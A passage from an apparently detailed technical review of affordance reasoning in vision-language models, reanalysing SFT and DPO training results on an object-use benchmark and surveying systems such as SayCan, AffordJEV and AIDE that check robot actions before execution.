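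The SFT loss depends only on the probability of each token in the positive response. Suppose the next word in that response is "bare", describing the blade's edge, and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss for that word is −log 0.6, or 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "uncoated", which would be just as accurate, or to "rubber-coated", which would be made up.

SFT makes invented details less likely indirectly, because raising the probability of "bare" lowers the probability of everything else. But it penalizes a false description no more than a harmless synonym. In DPO with hard negatives, "soft rubber coating" is part of the rejected response, so its probability enters the loss directly. Qian and colleagues add the DPO stage for this reason.

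DPO can directly penalize only the invented attributes that appear in its pairs. GPT-5.4 made these up on request, and they may differ from the ones a small Qwen model tends to invent. Yang, Luo and colleagues found that DPO works better with responses similar to the model's own, so Qwen's own mistakes might make better rejected responses. Collecting them would take more work because someone would have to check that each one was really a mistake.

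### Other ways to use structured affordance knowledge

*SYNTHIA* (Ha, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a similar record of objects and parts to train an image generator, Kandinsky 3, to design new objects. The record covers 590 kinds of object, 1,172 parts and 686 affordances. Training used 600 pairs of functions in three stages, starting with pairs that familiar objects already combine, such as sitting and resting, and ending with pairs from very different objects, such as driving and vacuuming.

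For each pair, another image generator, DALL-E, drew examples of new designs with both functions. The training loss was

$$L=L_{\text{pos}}-\gamma L_{\text{neg}},$$

where *L*_pos includes the difference between the generated image and one of these designs, *L*_neg is its difference from an existing object that has some of the functions, and γ sets the weight of the second term. The generator therefore learned to produce images like the new designs and unlike familiar objects.

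Both projects use contrastive training, but *SYNTHIA* trains its model to avoid existing designs, while Qian and colleagues train theirs to avoid claims that the evidence doesn't support. *SYNTHIA*'s knowledge base would be hard to use for that second purpose because, as *CreativityBench* points out, it omits the physical attributes that make a use possible. It can link a table leg to support, but it lacks the information needed to explain why a cracked or flimsy leg would fail.

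People rated *SYNTHIA*'s designs above those of three other image generators. Its designs averaged 4.06 out of 5 for combining the functions in one coherent object and 3.38 for practicality. The ratings covered only ten pairs of functions, and people judged the pictures without testing whether the objects would work.

*Afford-X* (2025) describes a way to get training data without generating pictures, by automatically converting datasets for object detection into datasets for affordance reasoning.

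Knowledge can also go into the prompt instead of the training data, as with the rules that Jiang and colleagues gave models during their guessing game. The researchers checked each rule against objects known to have the use in question. If the rule missed one, the language model that wrote it could add an alternative condition but could not tighten the existing ones, so revision could only broaden the rule. The researchers didn't test the rules on objects that lack the use. A rule that anything thin and rigid can scrape wax off a varnished table would cover the dustpan, but no later step would exclude the steel spatula.

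## What the affordance training changed, and what it can show

After both stages of training, Qwen3-VL-4B solved more of the image tasks than any untrained model that Qian and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4, which wrote the training examples. Its gold-correct rate rose from 15.6 to 41.7 percent, while the best untrained model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 24.0 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 19.2 to 39.3 percent. In the table, "normal" and "hard" refer to the kind of rejected response used in DPO.

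| Model and training | Gold-correct (%) | Entity-correct (%) | Turns per task | Parts inspected per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 15.6 | 39.3 | 18.9 | 4.4 |
| 4B, SFT | 20.4 | 36.9 | 17.9 | 9.7 |
| 4B, DPO (normal) | 20.1 | 52.9 | 31.7 | 12.4 |
| 4B, DPO (hard) | 24.0 | 54.7 | 12.8 | 3.8 |
| 4B, SFT then DPO (hard) | 41.7 | 58.3 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| 8B, untrained | 19.2 | 44.1 | 13.5 | 3.8 |
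| 8B, SFT | 27.3 | 58.9 | 15.6 | 7.7 |
| 8B, DPO (normal) | 25.8 | 57.7 | 18.5 | 6.4 |
| 8B, DPO (hard) | 26.1 | 50.8 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| 8B, SFT then DPO (hard) | 39.3 | 58.3 | 8.1 | 2.3 |

The two-stage models improved at choosing the object, and more so at choosing the part. When the 4B model chose the right object, it also chose the right part 40 percent of the time before training and 72 percent after both stages. For the 8B model, this rate rose from 44 to 68 percent. SFT alone had already brought the 8B model's entity-correct rate to 58.9 percent, so adding DPO improved only its choice of part.

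### Which gains are larger than chance

With *n* = 333 test tasks, a gold-correct rate *p* has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.417\times 0.583}{333}}\approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7 percentage points for the best model. The usual 95 percent margin is about twice that. The next table gives differences between variants in percentage points, with margins that treat the two scores as independent.

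| Comparison | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT against untrained | 4.8 ± 5.8 | 8.1 ± 6.4 |
| DPO (normal) against untrained | 4.5 ± 5.8 | 6.6 ± 6.3 |
| DPO (hard) against untrained | 8.4 ± 6.0 | 6.9 ± 6.3 |
| DPO (hard) against DPO (normal) | 3.9 ± 6.3 | 0.3 ± 6.7 |
| Both stages against untrained | 26.1 ± 6.6 | 20.1 ± 6.7 |
| Both stages against SFT | 21.3 ± 6.8 | 12.0 ± 7.1 |
| Both stages against DPO (hard) | 17.7 ± 7.0 | 13.2 ± 7.1 |

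The two-stage gains are far too large to be sampling error. The 4B model's gains from SFT alone and from DPO with normal negatives could be due to chance, and the 8B model's single-stage gains only just exceed their margins. All the variants answered the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would probably be more precise, but the paper doesn't give the results needed for one. However, these margins don't include the variation between training runs, and the paper appears to report one run per variant.

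A check on the output format gives some idea of how much factors other than the training can affect the scores. In the main setting, the model reasons freely and then writes its action in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. In the stricter version, the reasoning must also go inside the JSON. The two-stage models still scored best, at 38.4 percent for 4B and 34.5 percent for 8B. Qian and colleagues conclude that the gains don't depend on a particular format, which is right for the two-stage models.

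The single-stage results are much less stable. With pure JSON, the 4B model scored 25.2 percent after SFT instead of 20.4, and the 8B model scored 23.4 percent instead of 27.3. The 8B model's entity-correct rate after SFT was 42.9 percent instead of 58.9. It isn't clear whether the researchers retrained the models for this check or only changed the test prompt. In either case, a 16-point difference on the same tasks is a reason not to read much into how the single-stage variants rank.

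The check is itself flawed, because one of its two before-and-after comparisons probably mixes prompt formats. The untrained models' scores are identical in both sets of results, down to the third decimal of the average number of turns. Two separate runs with different prompts would be very unlikely to match that closely, so the researchers probably ran the untrained models in only one format. This barely affects the main result, because the 4B model more than doubled its score in both comparisons.

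### What hard negatives contributed

Qian and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to hard negatives, which they say teach a model to reject plausible but misleading evidence. They didn't report results for SFT followed by DPO with normal negatives, which would test this. Their results show that adding DPO with hard negatives after SFT helps a lot, but not whether the negatives had to be hard.

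Without SFT, hard negatives outperformed normal ones for both model sizes and in both formats, but the differences, which ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points, were all within sampling error.

The type of negative had a clearer effect on search length. DPO with normal negatives lengthened the 4B model's searches from 18.9 to 31.7 turns, while hard negatives shortened them to 12.8. A likely reason is that GPT-5.4, which wrote the normal negatives from the same information as a model in the test, takes only about four turns per task when it runs the search itself. Many of its normal negatives are then probably early answers, and training against them would teach a model to delay answering. The hard negatives mostly followed the planned order of inspections, so they would not have this effect. If so, the two types differ in when they answer as well as in whether they invent attributes, so comparing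 them can't isolate the effect of invented attributes.

It's also unclear why the two stages work so well together. For the 4B model, the separate gains from SFT and hard-negative DPO add up to 13 points, but the gain from using both was 26. SFT may bring the model's own writing closer to the preferred responses, which Yang, Luo and colleagues found makes DPO work better. Running DPO with preferred responses in Qwen's own words would test this.

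### Shorter searches with fewer repeats

The untrained 4B model inspected an average of 3.9 different objects and 4.4 different parts per task. With one turn for the answer, that accounts for about 9 of its 19 turns, so it must have used most of the other ten on things it had already seen. After SFT, new inspections and the answer accounted for 17.3 of 17.9 turns. SFT therefore almost eliminated the repetition without making the search much shorter. The training examples come from a stack that removes each item after inspection, so they never show a model going back, and imitation seems to teach this behavior well.

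Adding DPO cut the 4B model's search to 6.2 turns. The share of tasks in which it returned to a part fell from 46.9 percent before training to 9.0 percent after both stages, and the share in which it returned to an object fell from 12.6 to 1.8 percent. For the 8B model, the share of tasks with a return to a part fell from 30.0 to 7.8 percent. Part of the decline comes from shorter searches, since a model that takes six turns has fewer chances to repeat itself than one that takes nineteen.

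The researchers also measured the share of inspected parts that were either the correct part or one with a similar use. The two-stage models had the highest shares, 59.4 percent for 4B and 60.5 percent for 8B. SFT alone lowered the share below that of the untrained models, because a thorough search opens many irrelevant parts. These results fit the project page, where Qian and colleagues say that SFT makes exploration disciplined and DPO steers it toward useful candidates.

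Another of their measures is harder to interpret because it depends on the length of the search. They recorded how far through the search each useful part was found, as a fraction of the whole. The two-stage model kept finding such parts until late, which they take as a sign that it doesn't guess too soon. But the third turn is halfway through a six-turn search and only a sixth of the way through an eighteen-turn one, so discoveries would look later in a shorter search even if they happened on the same turn.

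### The towel and the shower rod

In the bathroom task, the untrained 8B model chose the towel on turn 3 and never found the rubber pads on the ends of the shower rod. The two-stage 8B model also looked at the towel first, but kept searching. By turn 8 it had examined the parts of a safety razor. It judged that the rubberized handle had good grip but was too firm to cushion a hook, then opened the shower rod "to see if any part can be repurposed as a buffer".

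On turn 9, once it had the names of the rod's parts, the model wrote that the end pads were soft, pliable rubber and "the best candidate so far", and asked for the close-up. The description confirmed that they were soft rubber. On turn 10, the model compared the pads with the towel, reasoned that microfiber may compress or deform over time, and chose the pads as its answer.

The trained model's search and comparison are both better here. It returned to an object that is mostly rigid, found its one soft part and explained why that part would outlast the towel. The improvement on this task came from not stopping too early: the model took more than three times as many turns as the untrained model, although training shortened the average search.

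The instructions in the answer are less convincing, though their flaws don't affect the score. The instructions are to place a pad over the hook and press it against the wall, but the pad has to go behind the hook, where the metal touches the paint. The description lists the pads as partly blocked, yet the answer includes no step for taking one off the rod and nothing to keep the rod from slipping afterward. The answer also describes the pads as designed to cushion and spread pressure, which nothing in the description supports. Their name suggests that they are there to stop the rod from sliding.

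Qian and colleagues chose this case and two others to illustrate what training repairs, so the three can't show how common such repairs are. All three winning answers contain an unsupported claim. In the wrapping-paper task, the trained 8B model called a smooth lid non-slip. In the sink task, the trained 4B model chose the plastic comb of a beard trimmer instead of a razor blade, which is much safer. It then wrote that the comb's springiness would let it flex without breaking, although the description gave no value for springiness.

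### Better judgement or earlier decisions

The published rates allow a rough test of whether training improved the use of evidence. The paper reports how often a model had inspected the correct part before answering, with separate rates for answers that gave the right part and answers that gave the wrong one. If "part correct" in the paper means the same as gold-correct, these rates can be converted into task counts. The counts for the untrained and two-stage models come out as whole numbers, which supports that assumption.

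| Model and training | Tasks in which it inspected the correct part | Tasks in which it then chose that part | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 95 | 48 | 51 |
| 4B, SFT | 174 | 67 | 39 |
| 4B, DPO (hard) | 107 | 67 | 63 |
| 4B, SFT then DPO (hard) | 124 | 119 | 96 |
| 8B, untrained | 115 | 61 | 53 |
| 8B, SFT | 162 | 91 | 56 |
| 8B, DPO (hard) | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 8B, SFT then DPO (hard) | 135 | 123 | 91 |

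When the 4B model inspected the correct part, it chose that part about half the time before training and 96 percent of the time after both training stages. The obvious interpretation is that the model learned to recognize a suitable part.

But a model could get the same result by choosing a part first and then inspecting only that part. The two-stage 4B model opened fewer than two parts per task, so it compared few close-ups. Among untrained models that also open few parts, InternVL3.5-14B chose the correct part 84 percent of the time after inspecting it and Gemma-4-31B did so 86 percent of the time, yet they solved only 15.0 and 16.5 percent of the tasks. In the bathroom, the trained 8B model had named the pads as its best candidate before inspecting them up close. The two-stage 4B model named the correct part without inspecting it in 20 tasks, compared with 4 before training.

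With SFT alone, the 4B model inspected the correct part in more than half of all tasks, more than any other variant in the table, but it then chose that part only 39 percent of the time. With DPO added, the model inspected the correct part in 50 fewer tasks but solved 71 more.

Early decisions can't be the whole explanation either, because the decisions got better. The two-stage 4B model found the correct part in 124 tasks, against 95 before training, while opening fewer than half as many parts. About one in five of the parts it opened was the correct one, up from one in fifteen. It must have learned something about which parts are worth considering. The figures don't show whether it learned to judge parts from close-ups and descriptions, or to predict the answer from the problem, the names and the wider pictures.

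An experiment could separate these by changing the part after the model chooses to inspect it. For example, if the model chooses the pads, the close-up and description could show hard, cracked plastic. A model that uses this evidence should then go back to the towel. A simpler version would give the model the correct part and several alternatives in random order and check whether it still picks the correct one.

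The remaining failures appear to come mostly from the search. In 189 of the 194 tasks that the two-stage 4B model got wrong, it had never inspected the correct part, and in 90 it had not even opened the correct object. *SpatialAfford* (2026), which trained small models to find usable regions in images, concluded that improving where such a model looks is a key prerequisite for grounding affordances. Marking a region is a different task from choosing from a menu, but the conclusion fits these failures. More practice at judging close-ups would help the two-stage models little unless they also opened the right ones.

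### Whether the models hallucinated less

According to the paper's abstract, training substantially reduced hallucination. The main evidence comes from sorting wrong answers into error codes. For the 8B model, physical errors fell from 45.3 to 25.8 percent after both training stages. The largest drop was in affordance mismatch, from 31.2 to 18.9 percent. According to the text, practical errors and errors of risk or constraint disappeared.

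The text gives no separate number for hallucinated affordances in the narrow sense, which appear only in a chart. Subtracting mismatch from the total leaves 14.1 percent before training and 6.9 percent after, but this remainder also includes performance shortfalls. Since the remainder fell by about half, invented features probably became less common too, but the numbers in the text don't show by how much. They are better evidence for a claim about mismatch than for one about hallucination.

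The paper doesn't state what these are percentages of. They match whole numbers of tasks if the base is all 333:

| 8B model | Untrained | SFT then DPO (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 269 | 202 |
| Physical errors | 151 | 86 |
| of which affordance mismatch | 104 | 63 |
| of which hallucinated affordance or performance shortfall | 47 | 23 |

The four published percentages are probably shares of all 333 tasks, though the paper would have to confirm this. If they were shares of the wrong answers only, three of them would not correspond to a whole number of answers.

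On that reading, more than half of the apparent improvement comes from fewer wrong answers of any kind. Wrong answers fell from 269 to 202. If the mix of errors had stayed the same, physical errors would have fallen from 151 to about 113. They fell to 86, so the mix also improved. Hallucinated affordances and performance shortfalls together fell from 17 to 11 percent of wrong answers, a difference that chance could produce.

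The error counts are also incomplete. The trained model gave 202 wrong answers, of which 86 were physical errors and none belonged to the other two groups. The remaining 116 have no code, although the published instructions required GPT-5.4 to assign exactly one to every error. If wrong answers are taken as the base, the uncoded share is larger, at about three quarters of them. One guess is that the 116 belong to a group the chart leaves out, like the one in *CreativityBench* for workable but inferior answers. In that case, training would have moved many errors toward such answers, which would be an improvement. But until someone accounts for the uncoded answers, the claim that training eliminated the other kinds of error is hard to accept.

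The choice of judge adds to the doubt, because GPT-5.4 both wrote the responses that the models learned to imitate and sorted the models' errors. The preferred final answers include cautions and limits, so a trained model has probably learned to add them. GPT-5.4 could easily rate such an answer as safer or more practical than it is. It agreed with human labels on 92 percent of 50 cases, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 81 to 97 percent. The paper doesn't report how many of the 50 came from trained models, so this check can't rule out a bias in their favor. People could settle this by labeling a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them.

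A larger problem is that the analysis covers only wrong answers. The non-slip lid and the springy comb are unsupported attributes, but the answers containing them got full marks and so count as successes. Measuring hallucination would require checking every claim about a part against its picture and description, in both right and wrong answers, and reporting the share of claims that are unsupported. Otherwise, a model could become more accurate while inventing just as many attributes, and the analysis would not detect it.

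### Other explanations for the higher scores

DPO could have taught the models to write more thoroughly, since the hard negatives were vaguer than the preferred responses. Style alone can't explain the main result, because the score counts only the names of the object and the part, and SFT had already taught the models to write like GPT-5.4. Style could still help indirectly if listing every candidate makes the right one easier to find. Training with hard negatives as long and detailed as the preferred responses would remove this explanation.

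A second possibility is that the models got better at using the part names and the written summaries that come with each close-up, rather than the pictures. Qian and colleagues ran their tasks without images, but they discuss the results only for untrained models. Running the trained models without images, and then with images but without the summaries, would show how much of the gain comes from the pictures. Learning to read the summaries more carefully is worthwhile, but it wouldn't help someone who points a phone at a bathroom, because the photo would have no summary.

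The training and test tasks are also closely related. Both start from the same knowledge base, GPT-5.4 wrote both sets of problems, and the same image generator made the pictures. The two sets share no entity, but variants of one object count as separate entities, and the training tasks use 1,498 variants of what seem to be at most about 400 objects. If the researchers split the entities without regard to object name, almost every object in the test set would have a variant in the training set. There are enough names to have kept them separate, but the paper doesn't say that the researchers did so.

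Even with entirely new objects, a model could learn what kind of answer is usually correct on the benchmark. Gold solutions often involve a small or overlooked part of an ordinary object, such as an end pad or a guard comb, and a model that learns this pattern would score higher without understanding the physics any better. People rarely found the gold solution in the written tasks of *CreativityBench*, so common sense alone doesn't reliably lead to it. The image tasks had stricter screening and may be clearer, but nobody has reported human scores for them. If people also score well below 40 percent on them, the trained models have probably learned some patterns specific to the benchmark along with any general skill.

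### Replies from the researchers and missing tests

Qian and colleagues anticipate the objection that the knowledge base gives their models an unfair advantage. They reply that the models have no access to its labels or solutions during the test, and that what matters is whether the training improves unguided reasoning on separate tasks. This answers the charge that the models saw the solutions, but it does not establish how separate the tasks are or whether the improvement would carry over to problems from another source.

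They also say they don't present SFT or DPO as new methods. The training experiments are meant to show that the benchmark identifies a failure that models can learn to correct. The two-stage results support this modest claim well, since two models of different sizes each roughly doubled their scores or more in both output formats. The stronger claim, that the models learned fine-grained reasoning from attributes to affordances, can't be established without the controls above.

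The paper reports no test of the trained models on photographs, real objects or any benchmark other than its own, and there appears to be no independent replication yet. A small but informative test would be to photograph 50 real rooms, let people try the proposed uses, and compare the models before and after training. Using photographs would remove the written summaries and the neat list of parts, and trying the uses would let researchers credit any solution that works, including a towel that protects the paint.

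*VLAff* (2026) went further in this direction with a different skill. It trained Qwen2.5-VL to predict contact points and movements, then tested the results on two kinds of robot in real kitchens, with five tasks and ten attempts at each. The paper acknowledges a gap between the affordances a model learns from videos and the physical settings where a robot has to use them. A model trained on generated pictures and written attributes could face a gap at least as wide.

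## Checking proposed actions before a robot carries them out

Training improved the proposals from Qian and colleagues' models, but the best model still got more than half of its tasks wrong, and some of its right answers relied on properties the objects didn't have. The alternative is to leave the model as it is and have something else estimate whether each proposed action will work. The robot then moves only if the estimate is favorable.

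How useful a check is depends largely on where its evidence comes from. If a model mistakes a smooth key for one with teeth, asking it to confirm that the key has teeth will probably produce the same answer. A depth camera or a record of past attempts could reveal the mistake.

### SayCan: usefulness multiplied by ability

An early system of this kind was SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built at Google. They started from the problem that a language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the room has none or the robot can't use one. SayCan limits the language model to a list of skills the robot has learned, such as finding a sponge, and gives each skill two scores. If *i* is the instruction, *s* the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and ℓ the description of a skill, then

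$$\text{score}(\ell)=p(\ell\mid i)\times p(\text{success}\mid s,\ell).$$

One method scores each proposed skill by multiplying the language model's estimate that the skill is the right next step by a learned estimate that the robot can complete it. Multiplying makes sense if a completed skill helps with the probability the language model gives it and a failed skill never helps.

Everyday Robots, the robotics company that worked with Google on the project, illustrates this with a drawer that contains a banana but no candy bar. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

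| Skill | Language model's score | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the candy bar | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Pick up the banana | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The language model alone would choose the candy bar for the robot to get. SayCan chooses the banana, adds that step to its list, and scores every skill again. It repeats this process until "done" has the highest score.

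The success estimate is independent of the language model because it comes from attempts at the skills rather than from text. The researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is the probability of success. However, skills learned by imitation worked better at the time, and the robot could use those while the estimate still came from reinforcement learning. The estimate could then apply to a different controller from the one moving the arm.

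Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on a robot in a real kitchen with 101 instructions and report that grounding nearly doubled performance. According to Google's *Towards Helpful Robots*, grounding nearly halved errors in the version built on the language model PaLM. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech report that SayCan planned correctly for 70 percent of the 101 instructions and successfully carried out 61 percent. On the 15 longest tasks, the figures were 47 and 33 percent.

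SayCan checks whether the robot can perform a step, but not whether the step will accomplish the task. If a language model proposes using a steel teaspoon as a magnet to get a screw out of a drain, "pick up the teaspoon" will still get a high success estimate. The check can catch missing objects and limits of the robot's body, such as the lifting robot's inability to get underneath things on the ground. It relies on the language model to avoid hallucinated affordances and mismatches. SayCan also has no minimum score, so the robot takes the best option even when all of them are poor.

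### Imagining the interaction first

Later systems try to check finer choices, such as which part of an object to use. A4-Agent, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A4-Agent*, combines existing models without further training:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o in the full version, reads the task and describes a picture of someone doing it. For a refrigerator, this might be a hand gripping the door handle.
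2. An image generator edits the original photograph to match the description.
3. The vision-language model looks at both pictures and names the part to use.
4. An object detector finds that part in the original photograph, and a segmentation model outlines it.

On 3DOI, one of the image datasets in the study, the imagined picture raised the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions (gIoU) from 62.3 to 63.9 percent with GPT-4o and from 58.5 to 63.0 percent with the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On ReasonAff, A4-Agent also beat Affordance-R1, the model that Wang and colleagues trained to locate usable parts. A4-Agent scored 70.5 percent according to the paper's results table and 71.8 percent according to its text, compared with 67.4 percent for Affordance-R1.

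The imagined picture is weak evidence that an action will work. The image generator is a separate model and may have learned something about how hands hold objects, but it draws what the vision-language model specifies. It could restore a mug's broken-off handle if the request is to hold the mug by the handle. The instructions require existing objects to keep their shape, but no later step checks whether they did. The vision-language model must also name a part every time, so the picture can change which part the model names but can't stop the action. The study measured outlines on images and included no robot trials.

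### Matching common sense to the picture

Chen, Lin and Aakur (2025), in *CRAFT*, gave their system a verb and several pictures of objects, and asked which object could do the job. It takes a list of likely objects for the verb from a language model or from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense statements. For cutting, the list might include a knife and a saw. CLIP, the older image-text model, then measures how closely each picture matches each name. A picture *x* gets the score

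$$S(v,x)=\max_o\,[\phi(o,v)\times s(o,x)],$$

where φ(*o*, *v*) is how strongly the list links object *o* to verb *v*, and *s*(*o*, *x*) is CLIP's measure of similarity. After each round, names that resemble the top-ranked picture gain weight, and the system scores all the pictures again.

When the task was to pick the one correct picture out of five, using GPT-4o's list alone gave the right answer 45.3 percent of the time, and adding CRAFT raised this to 46.4 percent. The test had 100 rounds for each of 50 verbs, so a difference of about one point is near the limit of what it can detect. A system trained on labeled examples scored 60.2 percent.

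CLIP provides evidence that the language model lacks, but only about what an object looks like. A blunt knife still looks like a knife, so it would pass. Repeating the scoring adds no evidence. It strengthens the names that match the current favorite, which could entrench an early mistake. One of the five pictures was always correct, so the test never required rejecting them all. The researchers acknowledge that the extra steps require more computation, but they give no timings. They also didn't use a robot.

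### Verifying the object, then the part

AffordJEV comes closer to a real test of a proposal because its judge can reject everything it sees. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffordJEV*, divide the decision into stages. Given an object and an operation, such as a knife and cutting, the system works as follows:

1. The segmentation model SAM 3 finds the object. If it isn't confident, the judge chooses among several candidate outlines.
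2. Another model, PartGLEE, divides the object into parts. The judge gives each part a probability of performing the operation and accepts those above 0.5.
3. If the system is unsure of the object and no part looks convincing, it goes back and tries up to five other candidates.
4. The system divides the parts again. The judge can trim a piece from an accepted part or rescue a piece of a rejected one.

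The researchers trained the judge from Qwen3.5-4B, using human labels for parts in 1,230 photographs. It writes no explanation, so a persuasive but false argument can't influence it. The regions also come from separate models, which makes this check more independent than A4-Agent's. But the check is still visual, so it can't measure a blade's sharpness or a handle's strength.

| Dataset | AffordJEV, gIoU (%) | Best competing method, gIoU (%) | With a judge that made no mistakes, gIoU (%) |
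|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPart | 71.4 | 61.7 | 78.8 |
| UMD | 70.7 | 63.5 | 80.6 |
| IIT-AFF | 60.2 | 56.0 | 74.8 |

The judge trained on InstructPart's training photographs, so the other two datasets are the harder test. The last column gives the score if the judge had accepted exactly the regions that lay mostly inside the correct answer. The gap between that score and the judge's actual score is as large as 15 points, so the judge still makes many mistakes.

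Both the stages and backtracking helped. Without backtracking or smaller pieces, the InstructPart score fell to 66.4 percent. When the judge was given parts from the whole image at once, the score fell to 43.7 percent and the system accepted nothing in 319 of 835 questions. Every question had a correct region, so all 319 were refusals of valid uses. Li and colleagues don't give the number of refusals for the full system. The test included no impossible requests, so it couldn't show whether the system correctly refuses them.

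Backtracking also doesn't reopen the choice of object when SAM 3 is confident about it, however unsuitable the parts are. Li and colleagues count 6.3 requests to the judge per question, compared with 23.8 for a judge that takes one region at a time. They tested the system only on images.

### Rehearsing the motion

A robot can choose the right part and still be unable to reach it. In *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model proposes a position for the robot's gripper, and a motion planner, cuRobo, looks for a path that the robot's joints can follow without a collision. The system then shows the model a translucent robot in the proposed position and reports whether a path exists. The model can change its proposal, and the robot moves only once the planner finds a path.

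The motion planner checks a proposed movement against the robot's dimensions and a 3D map of the scene, without relying on the vision-language model's judgment. It can therefore reject a grasp that passes through a table even if the model proposed it. But the planner doesn't check what objects are for, so it would approve a clear path that brings a teaspoon to a screw, whether or not the teaspoon can turn it. A faulty map could also make the planner approve a collision or reject a safe motion.

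The researchers tested the system with Gemini 3.7 Flash on LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The system completed 28.9 percent of the tasks without stored skills and 75.6 percent with skills it had built from videos of other tasks, so most of the higher score comes from knowing the procedure. Show-Harness, an earlier system in which the same model acts without rehearsal, completed 6.7 percent. But the two systems also differ in their camera views and in how the model corrects small errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rehearsal.

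The 75.6 percent score also depends on exact 3D positions from the simulator. When the researchers estimated the positions from simulated depth cameras, the score fell to 71.1 percent. Scores were higher in a second simulator, robosuite, on simpler tasks with cubes. These tests didn't include the sensor faults and slipping objects of a real kitchen.

Tasks took an average of 31 calls to the model and 150 seconds, compared with 120 calls and 874 seconds for Show-Harness. That is still slow for a task like moving a bowl, but rehearsal may save time overall if it prevents failed attempts.

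### Faster checks from stored examples

*Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE, a system that tries to avoid the delay of consulting GPT-5 for every decision. GPT-5 handles unfamiliar requests, taking about half a minute per decision. For most decisions, AIDE instead looks up earlier requests that needed similar properties and compares the objects in view with pictures of the tools that suited those requests, which takes about a tenth of a second. If nothing matches well enough, the robot explores or AIDE returns to GPT-5.

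The researchers tested AIDE on 400 pairs of instructions and still images, a setup they call simulation. AIDE planned correctly in 83 percent of cases with generated images and 88 percent with photographs. SayCan, which they ran for comparison, chose the right tool in 42.5 percent of cases with generated images and 59 percent with photographs, and took about as long per decision as GPT-5.

The check isn't fully independent, because GPT-5 also wrote the stored examples and scored the properties used to find them. People screened the examples for errors, and a separate model compares the pictures. When the fast process failed, it detected that something was wrong only 57 to 64 percent of the time, so the robot could have continued despite many of the undetected errors.

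The researchers also tested AIDE on a real wheeled robot arm with six instructions. For each instruction, AIDE was correct in at least 96 percent of the camera frames. The nearly 4,900 frames cover only six tasks, and frames from the same run look much alike, so they provide less evidence than that many independent tests would. In two of the tasks, the robot skipped the final grasp.

### Plans for objects that aren't there

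Without a check, a language model can include an object in its plan that the robot will never find. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured this by creating conflicts between household tasks and scenes. Models received a task and usually a written list of the objects present, then wrote the goals the robot should achieve. The researchers added an absent object to the task, removed a needed object from the scene, or replaced the scene with an unrelated one. The table gives the share of objects in the models' goals that weren't in the scene, for tasks from the household simulator VirtualHome.

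| Model | No conflict (%) | Absent object added to the task (%) | Needed object removed (%) | Unrelated scene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no written reasoning | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

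The researchers describe increases of up to 40 times, but such ratios are unstable when rates are near zero. It is more informative that several models that ignored a stray object in the instructions still made plans that relied on missing ones when the whole task was impossible. Written reasoning didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash here, and the model's rate in unrelated scenes was about twice as high with reasoning as without it. Reasoning may give a model more chances to find a way to complete a task it should decline.

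A fourth change gave objects new names, such as "pail" for "bucket". Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate in that test was 31 percent, but a model that writes "bucket" is naming an object that is present. A robot that matches names exactly would still fail to find it.

Telling a model about its mistakes helped only partly. Chakraborty and colleagues listed the invented objects and asked three smaller models to revise their answers. In the unrelated scenes, Qwen-14B mentioned 71 percent of the missing objects it was tested on before the correction and 42 percent after it. A check therefore has to be able to block the plan as well as send corrections back to the model.

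Checking that every object in a plan exists is also not enough, because the plan may use the wrong object. When one model was asked to turn on a washing machine that was missing, it turned on the shower, which was real but couldn't do the same job.

Most of these models are now old, and newer ones may decline more often. The study scored written goals without having a real or simulated robot carry them out, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes would have caused damage. Tests with pictures covered only three small models and one kind of conflict. All three models made the fewest errors when they had both a picture and a written description.

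### Why some robot policies generate impossible motions

Vision-language-action models produce motions directly, so there may be no written plan to check. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that some of the invalid motions these models produce result from how the models are built. They define action hallucination as a motion that violates physical constraints, such as moving through a solid obstacle or past a joint's limit. This error differs from inventing a use for an object, although the same robot can make both.

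Many of these models start with random noise and convert it into a motion. The main argument assumes the following:

- The conversion is continuous, so a small change in the noise makes a small change in the motion.
- The noise comes from a connected range with no gaps.
- The safe motions form separate groups, with unsafe motions between them.
- The model sometimes generates motions from at least two of the groups.

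Suppose a robot can go left or right around a kitchen island, and one noise value sends it left while another sends it right. As the noise changes gradually from the first value to the second, the path must also change gradually, so some value in between sends the robot into the island. Nearby noise values give similar paths, so the chance of an invalid motion is greater than zero. Soh and Lim assume the model has perfect information about the scene, so better vision wouldn't help.

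They also calculate a minimum rate. Let the safe groups be at least 2*W* apart, and let *L* be the fastest rate at which the motion can change as the noise changes. For two equally likely groups, and leaving aside extreme noise values, their bound simplifies to

$$H\ge 2\Phi(W/L)-1,$$

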